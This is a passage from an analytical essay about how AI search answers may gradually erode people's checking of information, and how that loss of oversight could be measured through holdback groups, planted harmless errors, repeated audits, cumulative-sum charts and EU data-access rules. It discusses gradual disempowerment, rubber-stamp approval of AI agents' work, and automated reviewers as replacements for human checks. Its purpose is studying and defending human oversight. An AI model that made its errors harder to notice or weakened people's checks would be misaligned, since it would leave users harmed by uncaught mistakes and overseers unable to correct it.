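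Some websites that mainly provided answers suffered early. UCLA Anderson Review names the programming forum Stack Overflow and the homework-help company Chegg, whose shares collapsed in May 2023, a year before overviews launched. The programmers and students who used these sites were among the first to take up chatbots.

Most evidence of site closures comes from individual cases with several possible causes. Giant Freakin Robot, an entertainment news site, announced in November 2024 that it was shutting down. Its owner, Josh Tyler, blamed Google, mainly for ranking the site so low that few people could find it rather than for answering their questions with AI. Cases like this show that losing search traffic can close a publisher, but not how many independent sources AI answers have eliminated.

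Readers can return to a site quickly if the results page changes, as they did when Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews, but a site that has dismissed its writers will need longer to replace them.

### Tools that Google has withdrawn

Between early 2024 and September 2025, Google removed three features that had helped people look behind its results.

| Feature | What it was good for | Google's reason | What remains |
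|---|---|---|---|
| Cached pages, until 2024 | Seeing the copy of a page that Google had stored | Web pages now load reliably | Links to the Internet Archive's copies |
| Fact-check labels, until 2025 | Seeing a fact-checker's verdict in the results | Little use and little added value | Fact Check Explorer, a separate search tool |
| 100 results per page, until 2025 | Collecting a long ranking in one request | Google did not formally support it | Shorter pages of results, one after another |

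Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, explained in February 2024 that cached pages dated from a time when websites often failed to load. That was a fair account of why most people had used them, but a cached page also showed what Google's software had read, which is useful for checking an overview. A cached copy could have helped Xu and colleagues with the weather forecasts that changed before they could save them. In September 2024 Google began linking to the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, from the panel with information about a result. The Archive may not have a copy from the right day, and readers have to open the panel to find the link.

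In June 2025, Google announced that it would drop fact-check labels and several other special displays to simplify the results page. Fact-checkers can still submit their verdicts, and anyone can look them up in Fact Check Explorer. However, a person who goes there must already suspect that a claim is false. The labels could reach people who did not, though not many if Google is right that few searches showed them.

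The third change affected auditors much more than ordinary users, who seldom look beyond the first page. Until September 2025, anyone could add "num=100" to the web address of a Google search and get 100 results at once. Collecting the same list now takes about ten requests, which costs more, and the ranking may change between requests. Many websites cited in overviews don't appear on the first page of results, and a longer list would show whether Google had ranked them just below that page or nowhere near it.

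Many people in search marketing suspected that Google wanted to stop other companies from copying its results in bulk, though Google did not give that as its reason. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, which had supplied search results to Aral and colleagues and to Huang and colleagues, accusing it of evading protections against automated copying. Google and other websites have a legitimate interest in limiting such copying. According to Search Engine Journal, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth used by AI bots had risen by 50 percent since January 2024. But rules that block competitors' bots usually block researchers' bots too.

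Outsiders still have some access. Xu and colleagues carried out their large audit in spring 2026, and regulators in London and Brussels have begun to require Google to share some data. Access is also easier to restore than skills or sources, since Google could bring back the longer results page without retraining anyone or reopening a newsroom. Until it does, researchers can ask volunteers to record what appears in their own browsers, as Agarwal and Sen did, but they have to recruit and pay those people for every study.

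## Whether small, reasonable steps can add up to a loss of oversight

Google could give a sensible reason for removing cached pages and another for dropping fact-check labels. There were also good reasons for adding answer boxes, overviews and automated reviewers, which saved people work and sometimes improved the result. Together, such changes could still leave people with less capacity for oversight than they would have accepted if all the changes had been proposed at once.

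Writers in several fields described this pattern before AI search existed. Their examples differ from search in ways that affect how much they prove.

### A railway and a torture device

Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes a passenger railway in Ithaca, New York, that the economist Alfred Kahn used in 1966 to illustrate what he called the tyranny of small decisions. The train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took a bus when they could. The line earned too little and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of the same travellers. Each had only decided how to make one trip, but together their choices led to the closure, which they might have voted against if anyone had asked them. Kahn's test compared how much people would have pledged each year to keep the trains available with what they actually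 spent on tickets.

Someone who reads an overview and opens no link is in a similar position. She may want a good medical website to exist when she needs it, but a single visit from her makes no noticeable difference to its survival, so her clicks are poor evidence of what she would pay to keep.

The railway comparison is weaker on who decides, because the railway had to respond to its revenue, whereas Google designs its own results page, can see the total effect in its records, and can put links back. The travellers also knew their train had gone, but people may not notice when they lose a chance to check an answer.

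Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, showed that one person acting alone can reach a bad outcome through steps that each seem reasonable. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* quotes the rules, which let the man try out different settings each week but then require him to either stay at his current one or move up by one for a large payment (usually $10,000). He can never go back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so every move seems worth the money, yet the highest settings hurt so much that he would give up his fortune to return to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) repeats Quinn's everyday example, in which one more bite of food never makes anyone look fatter but very many bites do.

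The man is well informed and harms nobody else. He goes wrong because he compares each setting only with the one next to it.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, replies on behalf of standard choice theory. Extra money matters less to the man as he gets richer, while each increment of pain may stay just as bad. At some setting, the next $10,000 is for the first time worth less than the added pain, and moving up is a mistake even if he can't feel the difference. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution. Since the man won't know exactly where moving up becomes a mistake, Budolfson advises him to keep going until he can tell he has passed that point, then stop.

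This is good advice for someone whose pain increases as he goes, but people find out that search answers are bad partly by checking them, so a change that reduces checking also makes it harder to tell that things have gone too far. Unlike the man, however, a company can reverse a change. Some steps in search have also been large enough to notice. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks to outside sites by more than a third on the searches that triggered them.

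### Forgetting the starting point

In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. They measured losses from that baseline, so stocks could shrink for a century without any generation seeing the full decline.

In Pauly's argument, unlike in Quinn's puzzle, new people replace those who remember the starting point. Someone who began searching in 2026 may never have compared ten pages, and an engineer who joined a search company that year may think of an overview above the links as the ordinary design. But search has a short history, and many people remember the older results pages. Users didn't always check carefully then either. Students in the 2005 experiment often trusted the top link even after researchers had reversed the order, so a nostalgic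 baseline would exaggerate how much checking people have given up.

Experts can drift from their own standards even when they keep records and review every decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and her 1996 book popularised the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept such departures. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers used putty to protect the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed Challenger. Earlier flights kept returning, and NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

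Vaughan, in *System Effects*, finds the same pattern in the foam debris that led to the loss of Columbia, 17 years after Challenger. Each safe return set a precedent for the next launch. After a flight with damage, the next often had less, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Unusual incidents seemed unlikely to happen again, and common ones came to seem routine. Managers also had a launch schedule to keep, and NASA's annual funding depended partly on keeping it.

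Vaughan's account fits permission prompts particularly well, because people who approve hundreds of harmless commands get used to approving them without reading. The software developer Simon Willison passes on a similar warning about AI companies that treat their models' output as reliable.

Search companies, however, can collect enough data to estimate how often they fail, which NASA could not. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. Even if each launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, there was about an 8 percent chance that all 24 would be safe (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08), so NASA could not conclude from its record that the shuttle was safe. Google handles trillions of searches a year and could estimate its error rate closely by testing a sample of answers. It does need to run those tests, because the harm from a wrong answer, unlike the loss of a shuttle, usually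 happens where the company can't see it.

### Competition, and the argument about AI in general

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. If AI replaces that work, in their view, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too. This can happen through small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

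Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that doesn't, and may lose its customers. People will also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over. Losses in one area then make resistance harder in another, for example when companies use their profits to influence governments. They conclude that the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent and even lead to extinction.

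Competition is another reason a search company might carry on after seeing the danger. In *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency*, Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey (2025) think that if something stopped Google from replacing search with AI answers, competitors would gladly take its market share. They also warn that people's preference for quick answers doesn't show that those answers help them learn or verify anything.

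Most of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't apply to search. It depends on people losing their economic value as workers, whereas search companies need users, and their advertisers need those users to have money. A woman who stops opening links still has her job and her vote, and she can still call her pharmacist. Less checking could contribute to the wider process that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it is not evidence that the process has begun.

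Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the wider argument, pointing out that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, societies interpret new technologies, fight over them and sometimes reverse course, so a smooth decline without serious opposition is unlikely. He cites Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people may decide not to walk through.

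Search offers some support for Jedlička. Public ridicule led Google to fix the overviews that recommended glue on pizza, and complaints from publishers helped bring about the British rules on crediting sources. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would notice and resist, and replied that people may fail to coordinate because the pressures on each part of society spread to the others.

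I think Jedlička is right that the drift isn't inevitable, but resistance to changes in search has come mostly from publishers who lost income and users who saw absurd mistakes.

 Neither group has much reason to react when a plausible answer leaves out a condition about warfarin.

### When it pays a user to check

Simple arithmetic shows how checking can decline without anyone being careless. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. A user who counts only her own time should check when

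*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents, assuming that an error caught in time does no harm. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80 percent of errors, and an uncaught error wastes ten minutes.

| Chance of an error | Average saving from a check | What the user does | Answers with an uncaught error | Her average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
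| 15% | 1.2 minutes | Checks | 3% | 1.3 minutes |
| 9% | 0.72 minutes | Stops checking | 9% | 0.9 minutes |
| 9% | 0.72 minutes | Checks anyway | 1.8% | 1.18 minutes |

At the higher error rate, she spends a minute checking each answer and loses another 0.3 minutes on average to errors she misses. When the system improves, checking takes more time than it saves, so she stops. Her average time spent on checks and errors falls from 1.3 to 0.9 minutes per answer, but three times as many errors now get past her. Without her checks, the system's error rate would have to fall to 3 percent for as few errors to get through as at the start.

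The two error rates match those Oumi found for Google's overviews in October 2025 and February 2026, on questions harder than most people ask. The other numbers are illustrative.

Under the rule, checking is still worthwhile when a mistake would be serious. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that an overview omits something important about warfarin, and a five-minute call to a pharmacist would catch 80 percent of such omissions. The call is worth making if the woman with the sore back would lose more than about five hours to the mistake (5 ÷ 0.016 ≈ 313 minutes). She would lose far more than that to a serious bleed.

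To apply the rule, though, she needs some idea of how often the system is wrong. If she has stopped checking, she sees only the errors that are obvious without a check, so her estimate is likely to be too low. An overview also makes checking take longer, because she has to look for a second account that she might have noticed while choosing among ten links. Better links would shorten the check. If they cut it from one minute to half a minute, checking would be worth the time again at an error rate of 9 percent.

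### Errors that reach other people

A user who follows this rule ignores how her mistakes affect other people. If each error also wasted five minutes of another person's time, a check at the 9 percent error rate would save 1.08 minutes in total, which is more time than the check takes, but it would still take her longer than it saved her. The buyer who turned up for Matt Robb's keyboard lost time in this way.

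Her checks can also protect strangers, if she reports what she finds. Suppose 1,000 people get the same wrong answer, each check has an 80 percent chance of catching the error, and everyone who finds it reports it. If one person in a hundred checks, on average, the company is almost certain to hear about the error. If only one in a thousand does, the chance falls to about 55 percent. A few careful people can protect a large crowd, but each of them does all the work of a check and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Corrections also may not last, because the wording of overviews changes often.

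Mistakes can also do more damage when everyone makes the same one at once. People who opened different pages often made different mistakes, so a friend might have the right answer. If one system tells a whole town the wrong date for an election, asking a neighbour won't help, and the error could change the result. A system that is wrong less often may leave the average user better off, but its worst errors do more harm because they reach everyone.

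### How product tests pass each step

Companies usually test a new design by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with people who see the current one. If measures of success rise or hold steady, the company has good grounds to release the new design, so it matters a great deal what the company counts as success.

Search companies long treated a search without a click as a bad sign. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) drew attention to good abandonment, where users leave satisfied without clicking. This was a useful correction, because a company that counted only clicks would have penalised a results page that directly answered a question such as the time in Tokyo.

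Good abandonment is hard to identify because a satisfied user and one who has given up may both leave without clicking. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, describe Microsoft's solution, Session Success Rate. Trained judges watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each search had succeeded. A model trained on their verdicts predicts success from behaviour such as scrolling, clicking and rewording a query. A session's score is the average of the predictions for its searches.

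The judges rated 53.2 percent of 1,895 abandoned searches as successful, and 6.5 percent of 5,009 searches with a click as unsuccessful. Microsoft deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these rates don't apply to searches in general, but they do show that clicks alone are a poor guide to whether a search succeeded. The model was also better than Microsoft's earlier rule. On abandoned searches, its balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.45 for the earlier rule and 0.5 for guessing.

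But a search can look successful when the answer is wrong. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the judges inferred success from users' behavior without asking the users themselves. The paper doesn't describe anyone checking whether the answers were correct. When a user doesn't click on a result, the model counts it as a sign of success if they spend time on the results page, don't scan far down it, and don't reword the query in a way that suggests difficulty.

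The woman with the sore back would show all of these signs if she read an overview that left out the warning, believed it, and closed the browser. If she had scrolled down to compare several links and then searched again, her session might have looked less successful. The model combines several signals, so it wouldn't necessarily score that session lower, but it has no separate measure of whether she was checking. It measures apparent success, not whether she would have caught an error.

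Microsoft compared the new measure with the number of sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied users come back. Across 12 experiments, the two measures agreed in seven, disagreed in one, and gave no clear result in four. Sessions per user can't reveal uncaught errors either, because someone who never discovers a mistake has no reason to stop coming back.

Suppose a company tests two designs with the same error rate, but one makes errors harder to notice. People who use that design might reword fewer queries and feel more satisfied, so it would win the test. The people who run such tests do consider more than one measure. In one Microsoft experiment, clicks improved but predicted good abandonment (users finding what they need without clicking) fell, and the team investigated further before deciding whether to release the change. However, both were still measures of success.

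Across about 4,000 experiments, the new measure also detected a significant change about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did, which let Microsoft test each change on fewer people and decide sooner. Faster testing helps a company find improvements and make more small changes in a year, but the new measure doesn't measure how those changes affect the checking of answers.

### What ten small cuts leave

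Suppose a company makes ten changes, each of which reduces users' checking by 10 percent, and compares each new version only with the one before. Each test would show a 10 percent fall, but after all ten changes users would do only about 35 percent of the checking they did at the start (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The later cuts would also be harder to detect. The first cut removes 10 percent of the original amount, but the tenth removes less than 4 percent of it. If the share of people who check fell from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, a test would need about three times as many users to detect another 10 percent fall.

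The actual history of search is less regular. The arrival of AI Overviews reduced clicking by far more than a tenth in one step, and Google's new links in 2026 may have increased clicking. If five of the ten changes had each raised checking by 10 percent and the other five had each cut it by 10 percent, about 95 percent of the original checking would remain. The calculation shows that most checking can disappear even if a company passes every test, as long as the changes mostly run in one direction. It doesn't estimate how much checking has actually been lost.

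A large fall in checking isn't necessarily harmful either. If only a third of the checks remained but errors had become ten times rarer, fewer errors would usually get through than before. Something else may also have taken over the checking.

### What could replace the missing checks

Hardwig's defence of relying on experts applies fully here. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that writing, arithmetic and computers all let people offload mental work, and that people often reorganised their thinking and specialised as a result. For example, someone who no longer checks the date of Mother's Day has more time for questions about her medicine.

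This defence holds if someone competent has taken over the check and the user has good reason to think so. A pharmacist meets both conditions, but Google did not meet the first when its snippets gave contradictory answers about reptiles. Gutoreva and colleagues see the danger in delegating without clear boundaries, and suggest that systems should have to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

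Central audits could do better than millions of casual checks. A person who asks 20 questions should expect about three errors from a system that is wrong 15 percent of the time and about two from one that is wrong 9 percent of the time, so she is unlikely to notice the difference. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen answers could measure a 9 percent error rate to within about two percentage points. Auditors can also look for patterns that no single user would see, and the company can then fix a fault for everyone.

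NASA's Flight Readiness Review was formal, adversarial and open to all, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information. According to Vaughan, they ended up ratifying the decisions to keep flying. NASA's internal safety office relied on the agency for money and authority, and couldn't run independent tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected too rarely.

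Audits can replace users' checks if the auditors collect their own data, have secure funding, return often enough to catch changes, and can get errors corrected. Outside auditors of Google's overviews are independent but have little power to force corrections, and Google has made some of the data harder to collect. Even a good audit covers answers in general, so the woman with the sore back can't use it to check whether a particular answer is right for her dose.

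An automated reviewer can examine every answer or action as it happens. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated reviewer stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. If a reviewer could catch 89 percent of wrong answers without adding work for the user, a system with a 9 percent error rate would let through errors in only about 1 percent of its answers, compared with the 3 percent missed by the careful user in the earlier example.

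Nobody has shown that a reviewing model can reliably check the answers people get from search. It would have to make different mistakes from the system it reviews, because two models that rely on the same false page may both accept it. It would also need the relevant facts about the user. People would still have to test the reviewer on cases where they know the right answer, so some of them would need to keep the checking skills that others can safely give up.

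The last defence of small steps is that companies can reverse them. When nobody knows what a change will do, the most sensible approach is often to try a small one, watch the results and go back if necessary. Companies that can go back also avoid the trap of Quinn's self-torturer, who cannot. But reversal works only if someone notices the harm, has a reason to act on it and can restore what people have lost. Links are easier to restore than skills or closed websites.

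Restored oversight may not last. After Challenger, NASA hired more safety staff and began to track recurring problems. Budget cuts and the demands of building the International Space Station later undid some of those improvements, and each safe flight made the cuts seem more reasonable. Vaughan cautions that people who judge such reforms after another accident can easily forget the accidents the reforms prevented.

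## How a slow loss of checking could be detected

To notice a slow loss of checking in time to reverse it, someone would have to measure, in the same way for years, how often people check answers, how often they catch an error when they check, and whether people who have stopped checking could start again.

### What to count

| What to measure | Possible indicator | Who has the data | How it can mislead |
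|---|---|---|---|
| How often people check | Share of answers after which the user opens or previews a source, or looks for a second account | Search companies; panels of volunteers | A click may have nothing to do with doubt, and a call to a pharmacist leaves no record |
| How often checks catch errors | Share of people who notice a known error after checking | Researchers or companies that know the right answers | People who know they are in a test take more care |
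| Whether people could resume checking | How well regular AI users find errors without AI, compared with people who never had it | Researchers and employers | People may give up from surprise or boredom although they still have the skill |

Clicks are hard to interpret. In ordinary search, a visit of more than 30 seconds to a page usually suggests that the page was useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that after an AI overview, the same visit could mean that the overview left something out, or that it answered the question and made the reader curious about a related topic. In neither case was the reader necessarily checking the answer. To help tell such cases apart, the researchers put a short questionnaire under the overviews in a working search engine and collected 6,589 rated searches. They were studying satisfaction, but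 a company could use a similar questionnaire to ask a few users whether they had opened a page to confirm the answer.

Users can check some results without clicking, because a quick preview can show that a link is irrelevant. Clicks, previews and repeat searches need separate counts, because their total could stay level while quick glances replaced careful reading.

Approvals of an agent's work are even weaker evidence of checking than clicks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes measuring how long people take to review an agent's work. It is a warning sign if they get faster while approving just as often, or if they spend no longer on complex work than on simple work. A falling rate of disagreement with the agent could be another warning sign. Each of these also has an innocent explanation, since experienced people read faster and a better agent gives them less to object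 to.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives an extreme example from war, in which officers approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds. A record of those approvals would show that a human was involved every time. The paper argues that monitoring has to assess how good the oversight is as well as whether it formally exists.

### Early indicators of disempowerment

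Researchers have also begun to look for signs of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists their priorities, including finding the thresholds beyond which people lose too much influence. It suggests that long-term studies, or methods similar to time-series forecasting, might detect the process before its worst effects occur.

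The most developed attempt so far is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant could distort people's beliefs or take over their moral judgements and personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

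In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell why, though different kinds of people may have started sending feedback. Users also rated these cases more favourably than average, so a company that relied on ratings could miss the problem. Because the tool examined one conversation at a time, it couldn't show whether users later checked the advice elsewhere.

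### Keeping some people on the old version

Google's advertising researchers faced a similar problem more than a decade ago. They suspected that people who saw poor advertisements gradually learned to ignore advertisements, which a test lasting a few days would miss. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured this. Applied to AI Overviews, their method would have three stages:

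1. Choose two random groups of users and show both the same page for a while, to confirm that they behave alike.
2. For several months, show overviews to one group and only ordinary links to the other.
3. Show both groups the same page again and compare how often they check.

In the second stage, the groups behave differently partly because they see different pages. In the third, they all see the same pages, so any remaining difference comes from habits they formed earlier.

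The drawback is that nobody learns the result until the end. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore took a fresh random sample each day of people who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. They compared this group with people who had used the new version for months, measuring both on the same day, and could see changes in habits as they happened.

A typical study lasted about three months. Google used the results to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have favoured more advertisements. A search company can therefore measure a slow change in habits and act on it, at least when its revenue is at stake.

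To detect the combined effect of many small changes, a company would have to keep its holdback group on the old page through several launches. In the earlier example of ten small cuts, comparing other users with that group would reveal the total fall. The company would have to maintain an outdated page, and some users would miss improvements, so the group should be small and its members free to leave. Google's studies tracked people by browser cookies, which many people delete. A group kept for years would need something more stable, such as signed-in accounts.

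Some losses affect both groups equally. If a medical website closes because it has too few readers, people in the holdback group can't open it either, so the comparison won't reveal the loss.

Outsiders can build a holdback group too, as Agarwal and Sen did with their browser extension. In their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), they estimated needing about 125 people per group to detect a five-point change in clicks. Detecting a one-point change would take about 25 times as many, or more than 3,000 per group. Independent researchers can therefore detect a large, sudden change with a fairly small study, but a slow drift is much harder for them to detect.

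### Planting harmless errors

Researchers need known errors to test whether people's checks work. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was safe because it changed only the displayed text. A false search answer is riskier because people may believe and repeat it.

A careful experiment would use volunteers who agree to be shown some deliberately wrong answers over a few months. The researchers would choose questions where a brief mistake does no harm, such as the year a minor bridge opened, and leave out medicine, money and elections. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, would see the wrong year, and the rest would see the right one. The cited page would give the right year, so that anyone who checked could find the mistake. Software would record who opened the source and who reported a mistake. Everyone who had seen the wrong year would get a correction within minutes.

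Suppose 12 percent of the volunteers check and 80 percent of those notice the error. Then 9.6 percent would catch it (0.12 × 0.80). If 1,000 people saw the error, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. If the share who caught it fell in later years, researchers could tell from the records whether fewer people were checking or whether those who checked were missing errors more often.

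Volunteers who are warned about planted errors will probably check more than usual, so the results would overstate everyday checking. The results could still show a trend if the warning stayed the same from year to year. Leaving out the warning would give more realistic figures, but it would deceive people who had come for a fact, and someone might copy a wrong year into their homework before the researchers corrected it. Planting errors too often could also teach volunteers to distrust correct answers.

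A company could measure checking without deceiving anyone by studying errors that auditors had already found. It would correct the errors at once, then use its records to count how many users who had seen them opened a source or reported the mistake. The company couldn't choose which questions to study, and it would need users' permission to study their searches.

Researchers could use the same volunteers to test whether people can resume checking. A few times a year, the volunteers would use ordinary links to answer questions, and researchers would compare their results with those of a holdback group. Someone who did badly at first but recovered after ten questions had probably lost only the habit. A volunteer who still accepted poor sources after an hour of practice may have lost the skill or never had it.

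### Asking the same questions every few months

A fall in checking matters less if the answers are improving, so someone also has to track the system's errors. The audits by Oumi and by Xu and colleagues can't be combined to show a trend, because they used different questions and different tests of support.

A repeated audit would use the same questions and search conditions each time. The auditors might take 1,000 questions from real searches and establish the right answers by hand. Every three months they would run the questions from the same places and on the same types of device, repeating each one several times because overviews change from day to day. They would save the cited pages immediately, then score whether each answer was correct and whether the page cited beside each claim supported it.

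If the company knew the questions, it could improve those answers and neglect the rest. Auditors could publish half of the set, keep the other half private by mixing it in with other searches, and compare the results. Some correct answers will also change over time. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, reports in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that some overviews still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. The auditors could replace outdated questions a few at a time and run the old and new versions of the set together once to measure how much the replacement itself changed the score.

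Reusing questions also makes small changes easier to detect. If auditors drew 1,000 new questions each time, a fall in the error rate from 9 to 7 percent could be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 2.4 points. With the same questions, they can see which answers went from wrong to right and which went from right to wrong.

### Recording what a panel of people do

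Independent browsing panels, such as the one Pew used, let researchers see how people respond to answers without relying on the search company for data. To measure checking, the panel's software should save each results page as the person saw it, along with clicks, previews, scrolling and later searches. After a small random share of searches, it could also ask whether the person had checked the answer anywhere else, since it would otherwise miss offline checks such as a call to a pharmacist. Asking too often would remind people to check.

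When a panel's supplier changes, the old and new panels should run side by side for several months so that researchers can measure the difference between them. Without that overlap, the record could have breaks like those in SparkToro's zero-click figures. Privacy is also a problem, because searches can reveal illnesses and debts. Panel members should be able to pause the recording, but they will probably pause it for some of the questions where checking matters most.

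### Detecting a fall of a tenth of a point a week

Suppose people check 12 percent of the answers they get, and that share falls by 0.1 percentage points a week. The weekly figures vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about what a sample of 4,200 independent searches would give.

Comparing each week with the one before would be almost useless. The chance variation in the difference between two weeks is about 0.7 points, so a conventional test would register only a change of at least about 1.4 points. It would show a significant fall in about 3.4 percent of weeks, compared with 2.5 percent if checking weren't changing.

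A cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, adds up small shortfalls over time. Each week, the analyst subtracts the new figure from the baseline of 12, subtracts an allowance of 0.25 for chance variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero. In symbols, with *x* as the percentage of answers checked in week *t*,

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + 12 − *x*ₜ − 0.25)

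The chart signals when *S* rises above a threshold of 2.5. Without any chance variation, the total would grow like this:

| Week | Answers checked | Shortfall from 12% | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.8% | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.6% | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 11.4% | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 11.2% | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
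| 9 | 11.1% | 0.9 | 0.65 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 11.0% | 1.0 | 0.75 | 3.20 |

The signal comes in week 10, when checking has fallen by one point. Real figures would scatter around this path, so the signal could come a few weeks earlier or later.

A lower threshold detects a decline sooner but gives more false alarms. If checking is steady and the weekly variation is independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 2.5 gives a false alarm about once every 930 weeks, or 18 years. A threshold of 1.5 would signal the decline earlier, in week 8, but give a false alarm about every 118 weeks. Even with the higher threshold, a company with 100 separate charts for different countries and subjects would get a false alarm roughly every nine weeks.

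Real weekly figures are often not independent, because busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. Gwern tested advertisements on his own website from January to October 2017 and found that this pattern left standard tests with little power to detect a loss of readers, so he had to model it. In a cumulative-sum chart, a run of low weeks can add up to a false alarm, and an analyst needs to allow for such runs before choosing a threshold.

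The baseline matters even more. Suppose the company replaced the fixed 12 percent with the average of the previous four weeks. During this steady decline, that average would be 0.25 points above the current week. The allowance would cancel this difference exactly, so without chance variation the running total would stay at zero. After a year, checking would have fallen to 6.8 percent without a signal. Pauly's fisheries scientists made the same mistake over generations, by letting their baseline move with the decline.

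A fixed baseline can also be wrong. Four weeks of data leave it uncertain by about 0.25 points, and a baseline set 0.25 points too high would produce a false alarm after about 38 weeks on average. Half a year of data would be much safer. Charting the difference between ordinary users and a holdback group would be better still, because holidays and big news events affect both groups. Even a well-measured baseline of 12 percent only describes how much people used to check, which may have been too much or too little.

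### Who could require the data

Search companies hold most of the data that these methods need. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a legal way to access some of it. Its strictest rules cover services with more than 45 million users in the EU, including Google Search and Bing. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot under these rules.

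ChatGPT's new duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) begin in January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT qualified as a search engine, with 159.1 million EU users of its search function. It is less clear how far the rules apply when ChatGPT answers without searching the web.

Article 40 of the Act lets authorities request data, as van de Kerkhof (2025) describes in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*. It also lets researchers collect publicly accessible data and lets "vetted" researchers request internal data. To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research institution, study a systemic risk or a company's response to one, and publish the results free of charge, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). Researchers studying a loss of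 checking would have to place it under a recognised risk, such as harm to public health or media pluralism, which seems feasible.

Vetted access has been slow. The Commission reported in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) that national authorities had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. AlgorithmWatch had applied in the first week of the new rules to find out how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that it is already using its access. But Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reported from a conference twelve days later that the authorities had not yet approved any application.

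Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' own product tests, which could include holdback comparisons. But Article 40 gives access to data, so it helps only if a company has run such a comparison. Regulators who want evidence on slow changes would need another way to get companies to keep a holdback group.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals directly with human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. It also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

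The European Commission's published text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see difficulties in enforcing this awareness requirement. A person can know about the bias and still approve everything, so testing whether people catch planted errors would give better evidence that oversight is effective. The standards still in preparation could call for such tests. Article 14 would not apply to most ordinary search answers.

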